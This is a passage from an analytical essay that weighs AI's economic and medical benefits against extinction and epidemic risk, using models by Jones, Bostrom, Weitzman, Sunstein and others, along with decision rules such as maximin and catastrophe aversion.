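Economists have built models of the same trade in which AI brings rapid growth but might kill everyone. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which the *American Economic Review: Insights* published the following year, asks how long society should keep using such an AI. In the simplest version, every year of use makes people permanently richer at a growth rate g and carries a chance δ of human extinction. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times its starting level c₀, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Society picks the T that makes expected welfare as large as possible:

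e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from consuming c, with death counted as zero. It turns out that another year of AI is worth having as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones takes $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, which is $250,000 a year. That is about six times what the average American consumes, so v starts at 6.

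Suppose AI raises incomes by 10 per cent a year and the yearly chance of extinction is 1 per cent. In the first year, the expected loss is 1% × 6, or 6 per cent of consumption, and the gain is 10 per cent, so using AI is worthwhile. If the chance of extinction is 2 per cent, the loss is 12 per cent, and society should never start. Jones made up both extinction risks for illustration, but the example shows that a difference of one percentage point in a risk nobody knows can reverse the decision.

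As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to live for and extra money adds less to their wellbeing. How soon v reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. In that case v does not reach 10 until people are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years. In the model, it is optimal to accept a one-in-three risk of extinction over that period.

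Economists describe how quickly income loses its value with a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If it is 2, society should stop after only 4.5 years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the cumulative risk is 4 per cent. The reason is that wellbeing now has a ceiling. With today's American consumption set to 1, the formula becomes

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

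An average American today has a wellbeing of 6, and someone with infinite wealth has 7. Infinite wealth would therefore raise the average American's wellbeing by only a sixth, and few people would risk much for that.

Poorer people have more to gain. With the same formula, v is 2.5 for someone who consumes half as much as the average American and 13 for someone who consumes twice as much. If the chance of extinction were 2 per cent a year, the poorer person should accept another year of AI and the average American should refuse it, though both would face the same danger whatever either decided.

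Jones's second model replaces the yearly hazard with a single risk at the start and also lets AI reduce ordinary deaths. Without AI, incomes grow by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite income | Infinite income, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
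| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

For infinite income, the gain from 6 to 7 is one seventh of what people would end up with, so they should risk at most 1/7 if the alternative is to stay as they are. But ordinary growth would deliver part of the gain anyway, which in this case halves the maximum risk to 1/14, or 7.1 per cent.

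Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 per cent, far more than infinite income does. Extra money has diminishing returns, but extra years of life are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as the risk. For anyone with a risk aversion of 2 or more, the case for accepting a serious danger therefore depends much more on medicine than on income. In this model, halving the death rate means doubling life expectancy to 200 years, so the case also depends on AI achieving that.

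Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious answer. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75 per cent with growth of 30 per cent under an AI that has taken control of the economy. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 per cent, they find that society should accept at most a 0.28 per cent chance of immediate extinction. With logarithmic utility, the limit is about 45 per cent. They leave out deliberate misuse, so the risk from lone attackers would add to the risk they consider.

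The 0.28 per cent seems to depend on an implausibly high value of life. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death. With a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's six. A statistical life would then be worth around $700 million, far more than what people pay for safety suggests. If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption and their other assumptions stay the same, the acceptable risk rises to about 16 per cent. Their logarithmic case implies a value of about 11 years, which is much more believable.

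Growiec and Prettner also find that, even with logarithmic utility, society should give up 87.5 per cent of its consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because an economy growing by 30 per cent a year makes up for an eightfold cut in about seven years. With growth of only 5 per cent, they find that society should still give up about 71 per cent, which would take about 25 years to make up.

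In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes ordinary growth and still finds a case for heavy spending to reduce extinction risk. If there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction over the next decade, and spending can remove up to half of that risk, the best budget is 15.8 per cent of output a year. The average across ten million simulations with different assumptions is 8.1 per cent, but in a third of them the best budget is zero, usually because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it.

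### When the catastrophe is not extinction

None of these results applies directly to lone attackers. The average epidemic in Righetti's analysis kills 2.5 million people, or about 0.03 per cent of humanity, and extinction would kill about 3,300 times as many. A 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction gives each person a one-in-100 chance of dying from it that year, compared with about one in 330,000 for a 1 per cent yearly chance of an average epidemic.

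Jones's rule still applies to the smaller danger because it depends only on each person's own risk of death. It treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and whether they are right depends on whether it is reasonable to depart from expected value. If one accepts the rule, the danger from lone attackers counts for little. Even 305,000 deaths a year would give each person a one in 27,000 risk of dying. Multiplying that risk by six gives 0.02 per cent, so a year of AI that left people permanently 0.02 per cent richer would be worth having.

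The spending results do not carry over either. Over ten years, 12,000 extra deaths annually add up to a risk of about 0.0015 per cent per person, and the best budget in Jones's spending model is already zero at a risk of 0.1 per cent. Biosecurity may still deserve money, because the zero depends on Jones's assumption that removing half of the avoidable risk takes a whole year's output. That might be reasonable for a danger nobody knows how to control, but some protection against epidemics costs a tiny fraction of that.

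A small chance of extinction could change this comparison. Suppose again that the chance that a lone actor causes an epidemic is 1 per cent a year, so that average epidemics account for 25,000 expected deaths a year.

| Share of epidemics that end humanity | Additional expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 82 |
| 1 in 3,300 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 820,000 |

If the share is one in a million, extinction is negligible. If it is one in 100, extinction accounts for nearly all the expected deaths, and AI has to cut other deaths by 1.3 per cent to make up for it. We have no data that could distinguish these cases. To cause extinction, a virus would have to reach every isolated community and leave no group of survivors able to recover, so it would differ from a virus that kills millions in more than strength.

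In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the chance that a natural or engineered germ would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 0.012 per cent, and biorisk experts put it at 1 per cent. Spread evenly over the period, those chances come to about 12,600 and a million expected deaths a year. The lower figure is almost the same as Righetti's estimate for ordinary epidemics. Lone attackers with AI account for only part of either figure, since both include natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks by states. Still, extinction should be the main worry for a reader who trusts the experts, but not necessarily for one who trusts the superforecasters.

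### Future generations and discounting

The calculations so far count only people alive today. An epidemic that kills 2.5 million people has little effect on the number born in later centuries, whereas extinction would prevent all of those births. At the present rate of 130 million births a year, 130 billion people would be born in the next thousand years, about 16 times as many as are alive now. If their lives count equally, extinction adds as much to the expected loss as ordinary epidemic deaths do, even if only one epidemic in 55,000 causes it.

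Discounting future lives can remove nearly all of their weight from the comparison. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, everyone who will ever be born counts the same as 4.3 billion people today, or about half the present population. At 0.1 per cent, they count the same as 130 billion. Economists have a good reason to discount money, since people in the future will probably be richer and need it less, but that reason doesn't apply to lives.

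In Jones's models, giving more weight to the future can justify either more caution or less. In the 2025 paper, including one future generation of the same size as the present one raises optimal safety spending from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of output. In the earlier model, with infinite income and a risk aversion of 2, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable chance of extinction from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable chance from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation benefits from longer lives.

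That last number depends on the questionable assumption that, without AI, the death rate stays at 1 per cent for ever. If slower research would have halved it within a century or two anyway, AI only brings the gain forward, and later generations bear the risk of never existing without any benefit to them. It would then be absurd to accept a 91 per cent chance of extinction.

For epidemics that leave most people alive, discounting matters only if the harm and the benefits arrive at different times, which they may well do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that "weak links", the tasks that still need people, will hold back growth even as AI becomes excellent at everything else. Weak links may also make the dangers arrive sooner, because an attacker can do great damage by breaking only one part of a system. One of his examples is somebody using AI to hack a virology laboratory.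 Conversable Economist's summary of the essay, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), stresses how long the large gains could take.

If AI adds 12,000 deaths a year for 30 years but saves no lives until the last 15, it must cut other deaths by 0.04 per cent in those later years to break even, or by 0.05 per cent with a 3 per cent discount rate. The discounted figure is more than double the original, but the original was so low that the result hardly changes. Delayed benefits would matter much more if the risk were near the top of Righetti's range.

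### The cost of delay

People will go on dying of diseases that AI might have cured while the world waits for it to become safer. If AI medicine could reduce deaths by 1 per cent, it would save 1,700 people a day. A week's delay would then lead to about 12,000 deaths, as many as lone attackers would cause in a year on Righetti's main estimate. Because the attacks would continue after the one-off delay, a precaution that delayed the medicine by a week and prevented half of the attack deaths each year would take two years to save as many lives as the delay lost.

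Bostrom applies this reasoning to superintelligence in its most extreme form. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average life whenever

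(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 per cent. The answer is sensitive to the 1,400 years. If success meant only 20 more years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. At current death rates, the average person has roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during a one-year delay. If that year would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 15 per cent, it is worth waiting, because the chance of surviving both dangers rises from 80 to 83 per cent. If it would reduce the risk only from 4 to 3 per cent, the chance of surviving falls from 96 to under 95 per cent, and it is better to go ahead. In most of Bostrom's cases the best delay is a few years at most. He favours moving fast until the system exists and then pausing briefly, because he expects researchers to learn most about its safety once they can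 test it.

Houlden, who extended Jones's growth model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, also looked at pauses. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code and found that some pause was best under certain assumptions for which his original results had favored no pause.

Bostrom gives biological weapons as a reason to keep a pause short. AI just short of superintelligence might spread the ability to make them, and people would remain exposed until more capable AI could help with defence. He finds that even if ordinary death rates doubled, the best pause would shrink only modestly. On Righetti's main estimate, lone attackers would raise death rates by 0.02 per cent, so they give almost no reason to shorten the pause. They would matter to the timing only if they were thousands of times more dangerous than Righetti estimates.

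Hardly anyone would accept the 97 per cent gamble for themselves. A 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years comes to 42 years on average, slightly more than 40, but it also means a 97 per cent chance of dying today. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. When he allows for such caution, the recommended delays get longer, though not dramatically. He assumes mild risk aversion, based on health economics, and people may be much more cautious about a gamble that includes their children and everybody they know.

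In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects more fundamentally. Bostrom counts only people alive today, although much of his earlier work was about the vast number who might live in the future. He also assumes that people want long and pleasant lives and gives little weight to anything else they care about, such as whether humanity survives them. Bostrom does not mention consent either, and Häggström thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk on their behalf.

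Bostrom's defence is that he was examining one point of view, not recommending it. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* states in its conclusion that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the online discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance. This is a large concession because he had found in earlier work that even very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if they made extinction less likely.

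Häggström's point about future generations has less force when the threat is a lone attacker, since most of the epidemics such a person might cause would leave humanity's future intact, but his point about consent has more force. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than healthy, comfortable people do, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. The same is true of AI medicine, if it reaches them. A virus can cross the world in weeks, while new treatments often take years to reach the poorest countries, so some of the people with the most to gain could face the danger long before they saw any benefit.

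## Whether a rare catastrophe should count for more than its expected deaths

Suppose that each of a million people faces a separate one-in-a-million chance of death, or that there is a one-in-a-million chance that all of them die together. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, and so is the expected number of deaths, which is one. But with separate risks, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies, a 37 per cent chance that exactly one person does, and about a one-in-nine-million chance that ten or more do. With the shared risk, almost certainly nobody dies, and the only other possible outcome is that all million do.

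A comparison of expected lives lost and saved treats 12,000 expected deaths a year from rare epidemics as equal to 12,000 separate deaths a year. If a shared risk is worse than separate ones, AI would have to save more lives to make up for the epidemics.

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as preferring the less spread-out of two distributions with the same expected number of deaths. One of their examples supports this preference and another opposes it. The President and Vice President of the United States don't fly together, because one crash could kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and know that one of the four available planes is defective. If they take a plane each, one of them is sure to die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, each person's risk is still one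 in four, but nobody will be left to mourn the others. Schelling thought society should encourage them to share a plane.

Schelling's reason for separating the President and Vice President hardly applies to epidemics. It applies only if the deaths would break something that the survivors depend on. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would leave more than 99.9 per cent of humanity alive, including most of the victims' relatives.

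### Spreading risk equally

Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) showed that catastrophe aversion conflicts with the idea that people should share risks equally. For example, one of two people can bear a 10 per cent risk of death, or each can bear an independent 5 per cent risk. Expected deaths are the same either way, but both people can die only if they split the risk.

| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
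|---|---|---|---|
| One person carries the risk | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Each carries half | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% |

The expected number of deaths is 0.1 in both rows. Sharing the risk is fairer, but it creates a chance that both people die. Anyone who always prefers the fairer arrangement must therefore accept the more catastrophic one.

Keeney assumed that one person's death doesn't make another's more likely. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* points out that this limits the result's relevance to real catastrophes, and works out when the conflict between equalizing risk and avoiding catastrophe persists without that assumption. In the case of the million people, everyone faces the same risk in both versions, so equality can't settle which is worse. Equality also rarely conflicts with preventing attacks by lone actors, because measures that make an attack less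 likely protect everybody. The conflict would return if governments had to divide a small stock of vaccine between countries.

### What people prefer

Most surveys find little catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. Thirteen suggest that people accept catastrophes more readily than separate deaths, three suggest the reverse and three are mixed. In one study of 222 people, 67 per cent thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents on the London Underground were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20 per cent thought the single accident was worse.

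People's answers to this question are not very stable. In a problem devised by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Under one plan 400 of them die, and under the other there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Seventy-eight per cent of people chose the gamble, but when the same plans were described in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent chose the first. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) reported that most people preferred the certain death of one unidentified person to a separate 1 per cent risk for each of 100 people, which is the catastrophe-averse choice. When later researchers repeated the question, 42 of their 53 participants chose the separate risks.

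Fairness may explain many of these answers. In one study, 53 people chose how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone the same dose, leaving each islander with a 10 per cent risk of death, or give half the islanders a double dose and the rest none, leaving risks of 5 and 15 per cent respectively. All but one participant chose equal doses, although this slightly increases the chance of a very high death toll. Participants' choices almost perfectly matched their views about which option was fairer.

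These surveys are a poor guide to epidemics because most of them involved fewer than 1,000 deaths and all the choices were hypothetical. One of the three results in favour of catastrophe aversion came from a study of nuclear accidents, which frighten people much as a man-made plague does. Participants in that study focused on how many people an accident would kill and paid little attention to its probability, so their answers may reflect a mistake about risk more than a considered preference.

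There is also a good argument for ignoring whether deaths occur together. Suppose a government dislikes shared disasters so much that it chooses a separate two-in-a-million risk of death for each person over a shared one-in-a-million risk, doubling the risk everyone faces. Rheinberger and Treich note that a rule that counts deaths differently when they occur together can reject a policy that every individual would prefer for themselves. Someone who still thinks the shared risk is worse needs to say what harm it does beyond the deaths.

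### When deaths together do more harm

The most convincing reason to count a rare catastrophe for more than its expected deaths is that a large enough disaster damages the institutions that keep everyone else alive. Rheinberger and Treich discuss an example from Sunstein in which a government can remove one of three dangers. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has an even chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Each has 200 expected deaths, but Sunstein would deal with the first danger before the others. He thinks losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the American population when he wrote, would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200.

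A simple way to allow for such damage is to count an epidemic that kills d people as

d^γ

separate deaths. If γ is 1, only the number of deaths matters. If γ is above 1, each death counts for more in a larger epidemic.

| γ | An epidemic ten times as deadly is | An epidemic that kills 2.5 million is as bad as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 7 times as bad | 240,000 separate deaths |
| 1 | 10 times as bad | 2.5 million |
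| 1.1 | 13 times as bad | 11 million |
| 1.2 | 16 times as bad | 48 million |
| 1.5 | 32 times as bad | 4 billion |

Rheinberger estimated the 0.84 figure from people's choices about road accidents. Applied to a pandemic, it would mean more than 90 per cent of the deaths hardly mattered, which nobody believes. A figure of 1.5 is just as hard to accept, because it would make an epidemic that kills one person in 3,300 as bad as half of humanity dying separately.

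COVID-19 suggests that the right value of γ for epidemics of a few million deaths is close to 1. It killed at least nine million people, yet food still reached the shops, and in the United States the economic damage was much smaller than the loss of life. But an epidemic that killed a billion people might cause society to collapse. If so, the extra weight belongs mainly to the very largest epidemics, and no single value of γ fits both those and the smaller ones.

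Irreversibility is a separate reason for caution. Sunstein (2006) argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that when regulators know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. This applies to releasing a model's weights openly, because the developer can't take them back.

Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that releasing a model's files will save 2,000 lives a year and a 10 per cent chance that it will cause 10,000 deaths a year. Releasing it now would save an average of 800 lives a year. But if a year of testing would show which case is true, the developer could release the model only if it was safe, and would then save an average of 1,800 lives a year. Waiting loses 800 lives in the first year and saves 1,000 more in each later year, so it makes up the loss within ten months of the end of testing. This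 calculation uses only expected deaths and gives catastrophe no extra weight. It favours waiting only if the testing is informative, and the deaths of patients during a wasted year are also irreversible.

### Maximin and the precautionary principle

Some people would set aside expected values when the worst outcome is terrible enough. Under the maximin rule, one chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) uses an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the bullet is, B seems the sensible choice.

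The argument depends on people being unable to put a probability on each outcome. The economist Frank Knight called this uncertainty, as distinct from risk, where they can. As an example, Sunstein cites the philosopher Jon Elster's remark that a political scientist could no doubt produce a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would even consider acting on it.

John Rawls, the political philosopher whose work inspired Gardiner's version, thought maximin reasonable in special circumstances:

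1. People cannot assign reliable probabilities.
2. They care very little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could end in a way they can hardly accept.

The risk from lone attackers meets the third condition and perhaps partly meets the first. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the yearly chance of an epidemic, if AI can coach novices, runs from 0.15 to 12.75 per cent. That range is very wide, but it still sets bounds on the probability, and Sunstein calls such cases bounded uncertainty. The risk clearly does not meet the second condition, since people care a great deal about cures for cancer and dementia.

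Sunstein recommends break-even analysis when uncertainty has bounds. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having wherever in that range the true figure falls. The same method works for AI. The top of Righetti's range is 305,000 expected deaths a year, and AI would have to cut other deaths by 0.5 per cent to offset them. Someone confident that AI will do this does not need to know the true risk, provided it lies within Righetti's range.

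Another objection to maximin is that it can use up a society's whole budget. Sunstein imagines a country with ten, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and as many lesser disasters, some of them 90 per cent likely. If it spends heavily to rule out even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the disasters that are likely to happen. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but attractive in a few kinds of case. At the end of the 2024 article, however, Sunstein supports strong protection against catastrophes of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be unwise, even if people then take too many precautions.

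These positions are compatible if the precautions cost fairly little. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) defends a milder rule than maximin, partly because people don't always appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, and because politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. Someone who accepts those reasons can support more precaution than governments now take without giving catastrophes any extra weight.

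### Precaution can favour AI

A strong precautionary principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that such a principle "leads in no direction at all", because every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk.

Anyone who judges biological risk by worst cases must consider the worst outcome of holding AI back as well as that of spreading it widely. The worst outcome of spreading it might be an epidemic started by a lone attacker, and the worst outcome of holding it back might be a natural pandemic that better tools would have stopped. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, favours holding back only if the attacker's epidemic would be worse. Perhaps it would be, since an attacker can choose among germs and evolution doesn't aim to kill.

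The expected numbers are also similar. Righetti puts the yearly chance of a natural pandemic as large as COVID-19 at about 1 per cent. Barnsley and colleagues estimate that having vaccines within 100 days would have prevented about eight million more deaths in that pandemic. A 1 per cent chance each year of saving eight million people comes to an expected 80,000 lives a year. AI would have to achieve 15 per cent of that improvement to offset the 12,000 deaths from added attacks, and nearly 90 per cent to offset 70,000.

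Giving catastrophes extra weight makes little difference to this comparison because AI could both cause and prevent pandemics. If deaths in a pandemic count four times as much as separate deaths, so do the pandemic deaths that AI prevents. The extra weight matters when AI's benefit is preventing separate deaths, such as those of heart patients.

The danger of natural pandemics is an argument against stopping AI, but only a weak argument against controlling who uses which version, because vaccine developers can work with restricted models.

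### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) keeps the usual framework of expected wellbeing but reaches a more radical conclusion, which he calls the dismal theorem. He argues that for some dangers the expected loss has no limit, so cost-benefit analysis breaks down.

The proof begins with the assumption that changes in people's consumption follow a bell curve, in which extreme events are vanishingly rare, but that people don't know the curve's width and have to estimate it from limited past data. Allowing for error in that estimate gives a new curve that looks almost the same in the middle but has much fatter tails.

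Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, shows how much the shape of a probability curve's tail can matter. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed curve for how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles, adjusting both to give a 50 per cent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 per cent chance of at least 4.5°C. The fat-tailed curve gives a 0.8 per cent chance of at least 12°C, while the thin-tailed one gives about three in ten billion, and ordinary experience would not show which curve was right.

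In the proof, worse disasters are less likely, but they also make an extra unit of consumption more valuable to people left with almost nothing. With fat tails and the usual formulas for wellbeing, that value rises faster than the probability falls. The expected value of a little extra consumption in the worst outcomes therefore grows without limit, which suggests that people should give up almost anything today to protect themselves.

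Weitzman does not take the infinity literally. He removes it by setting a level of consumption at which life ends, which depends on how much people value survival. But the answer then depends on that value. Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, and wellbeing follows

u(c) = λ + 1 − 1/c

where today's consumption is 1, death counts as zero and λ is the value of survival. Jones's formula, 7 − 1/c, is the same with a λ of 6. People should pay to remove the danger until the wellbeing they have left equals 99.5 per cent of λ.

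| Value of survival (λ) | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |

Weitzman considers 100 a rough figure for an individual life and suggests that the figure for civilisation might be much higher. Nobody can measure the figure for civilisation, so the calculation can't determine whether to spend a thirtieth of the world's income or most of it.

The economist William Nordhaus doubts that real problems meet the theorem's conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he points out that the usual formula makes wellbeing fall to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Under that formula, people would have to pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid, however small its chance of hitting the Earth. But societies accept very small risks of ruin when removing them costs too much.

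Nordhaus also argues that tails must be extremely fat for the theorem to hold. In his simplified version, a number k describes how quickly disasters become rarer as they get worse, and the theorem holds only if people's risk aversion is at least k + 1. He examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that k was mostly between about 2 and 4.5. If k is 3, risk aversion must be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. But the data include no collapse of the whole world economy, which is the kind of event that worried Weitzman.

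An epidemic can kill at most the world's population. If each death has a finite value, the expected loss is therefore finite, and the strict form of the theorem does not apply. Nordhaus describes a weaker condition, in which rare events have a large effect on the total but the total converges as more of them are included. The risk from lone attackers fits that condition well, since about half of the mean estimated from Righetti's range comes from the worst 5 per cent of possibilities.

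Weitzman's argument still matters in the case of extinction, because people might value humanity's survival at far more than the combined value of existing lives. He listed biotechnology and pandemics among possible catastrophes, but judged a biotechnology disaster much less likely than a climate disaster. His main example was genetically modified crops. He argued that nature had already tried countless mutations without producing anything that ruined the planet, which offers little reassurance about someone trying to do harm.

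Even when the danger is extinction, the theorem can guide policy only if policy can change that danger. Nordhaus observes that if no available policy can prevent the worst outcomes, they have no bearing on which policy to choose. A filter on one company's chatbot may not reduce the risk of the worst outcomes if an attacker can download an equally capable model elsewhere.

### Giving worse outcomes more weight

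The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes a more moderate rule in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019). She argues that policymakers should give more weight to the worse possible consequences of a policy while still giving some to the better ones, partly because they are choosing for other people, including future people, without knowing how much risk those people would accept. She presents this rule as an alternative to the precautionary principle, one that takes account of the drawbacks of precautions.

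In Buchak's theory of risk-weighted utility, one starts with the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting it. With two outcomes, the value is

bad + r(p) × (good − bad)

where p is the chance of the good outcome. If r(p) equals p, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use p² instead.

Suppose the chance of an epidemic is 1 per cent a year. Squaring the 0.99 chance of avoiding one gives about 0.98, so the epidemic gets a weight of about 2 per cent instead of 1. Squaring therefore doubles the weight of a small risk. It also reduces the weight of uncertain benefits, so a cure with an even chance of working gets a weight of a quarter instead of a half. Together, the two effects mean that the expected benefits of AI would have to be about four times as large to justify it. For 12,000 deaths, the required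 cut in other deaths would rise from 0.02 to about 0.08 per cent, which is still very low.

The main objection is that the extra weight depends on how one groups decisions. A 1 per cent annual risk of an epidemic counts double when each year is judged separately. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one epidemic is 26 per cent. Squaring the chance of avoiding one raises the weight to 45 per cent, which is only 1.7 times as much. It isn't clear why dividing the same danger into years should make it count for more.

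The cautious choice also depends on which outcome one considers worst. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies to the argument that a risk-averse person who cares about the whole future should hasten human extinction to rule out a future full of suffering. It argues that, even if great risk aversion were justified, it might be better to work on reducing the risks that future people will face. Still, the argument for hastening extinction is a warning that giving extra weight to bad outcomes does not always favour keeping humanity safe.

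### Ignoring very small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton has defended the opposite adjustment, which is to ignore outcomes whose probability is low enough. This avoids Nordhaus's $10 trillion asteroid bill and protects people from anyone who invents a terrible enough catastrophe and demands money to prevent it. Weitzman objects to setting small, uncertain probabilities to exactly zero, because the cutoff is arbitrary and can determine the result.

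A 1 per cent yearly chance of an epidemic is not very small by normal standards, and neither is 0.15 per cent, Righetti's estimate for today. Engineers and insurers routinely deal with smaller risks. A government should apply any cut-off for ignoring small risks to the combined risk from all AI users, because it has to deal with all of them together. Dividing the risk among users can make it look negligible. If a billion people use AI, a combined risk of 1 per cent gives each of them, on average, only a one-in-100-billion chance of starting an epidemic in a year.

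Ignoring risks below a cut-off probability could change how much extinction counts. If one in a million lone-actor epidemics ended humanity, and the chance of such an epidemic were 1 per cent a year, the yearly chance of extinction would be one in 100 million. A cut-off of one in a million would exclude that risk, but if it were included, it might outweigh everything else on the highest values of survival. The superforecasters' estimate of the extinction risk from all germs, 0.012 per cent by 2100, comes to about 1.5 in a million each year, just above the same cut-off. It is uncomfortable that such a small difference in probability could decide whether extinction counts at all.

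### Small gains, deaths and consent

Some philosophers object to adding up gains and losses across people at all. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) describes a technician trapped in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuers could free him at once, but only by interrupting the broadcast of a football match that many people are watching. Scanlon thinks they should interrupt it no matter how many viewers there are, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as the technician's. By the same reasoning, a gain of $13 a year for everyone on Earth might not justify 12,000 deaths, although the two are worth the same in a standard cost-benefit analysis.

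This objection is strong against trading lives for convenience but much weaker against medicine, because a patient saved by a new drug has as strong a claim as the victim of an epidemic. If the health benefits alone outweigh the expected deaths, a follower of Scanlon can ignore the extra income and still favour AI. A model that mainly saves office workers time would be harder to defend.

Taken strictly, the objection also seems to forbid ordinary activities such as road transport, which kills many people so that others can travel conveniently. To avoid this, Johann Frick proposes in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) that we consider each person's prospects before anyone knows who will die. The 12,000 deaths come to a risk of 1.5 in a million per person per year, and a person could reasonably accept that risk in exchange for better medicine.

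Frick's approach helps only if the people who bear the risk also get the benefit. *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* describes projects such as power plants, which often endanger one small group and benefit another. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* separates the fairness of the process that exposes people to a risk from the fairness of the deaths that follow. A virus might kill rich and poor alike, but the process that exposed them to it could still be unfair if the rich alone had a reason to accept the risk.

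The break-even calculation can account for this if it is done separately for each group. Suppose a billion people have no access to AI medicine. If an epidemic affected everyone equally, about 1,500 of the 12,000 expected deaths would be among them. To leave them no worse off, AI would have to cut their deaths from other causes by about 0.02 per cent, the same as for everyone else. If weak hospitals made an epidemic twice as deadly for them, the required cut would be 0.04 per cent. Cheap diagnostic tools or a modest share of new vaccines could probably achieve that, but a large gain in the world average does not guarantee that this group would gain enough.

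Consent is harder to deal with. Nobody has asked the world for the majority agreement that Häggström demands, but the patients who would die while AI medicine was delayed haven't consented to the delay either. When every option puts someone at risk without their agreement, requiring everyone's consent rules out every option. It would be fairer to require that the people making the decision represent those who bear the risk. A company choosing when to release its own model doesn't meet that requirement.

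### Which rules change the answer

The table applies the main rules to two estimates of the extra deaths from lone attackers. For the rows with γ, it assumes each epidemic kills 2.5 million people. If epidemics vary in size, the largest ones would raise those figures further.

| Rule | Cut in other deaths needed to offset 12,000 | To offset 70,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.02% | 0.1% |
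| Ignoring very small probabilities | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Risk-weighted, with benefits at even odds | 0.08% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe aversion, γ = 1.1 | 0.08% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe aversion, γ = 1.2 | 0.4% | 2% |
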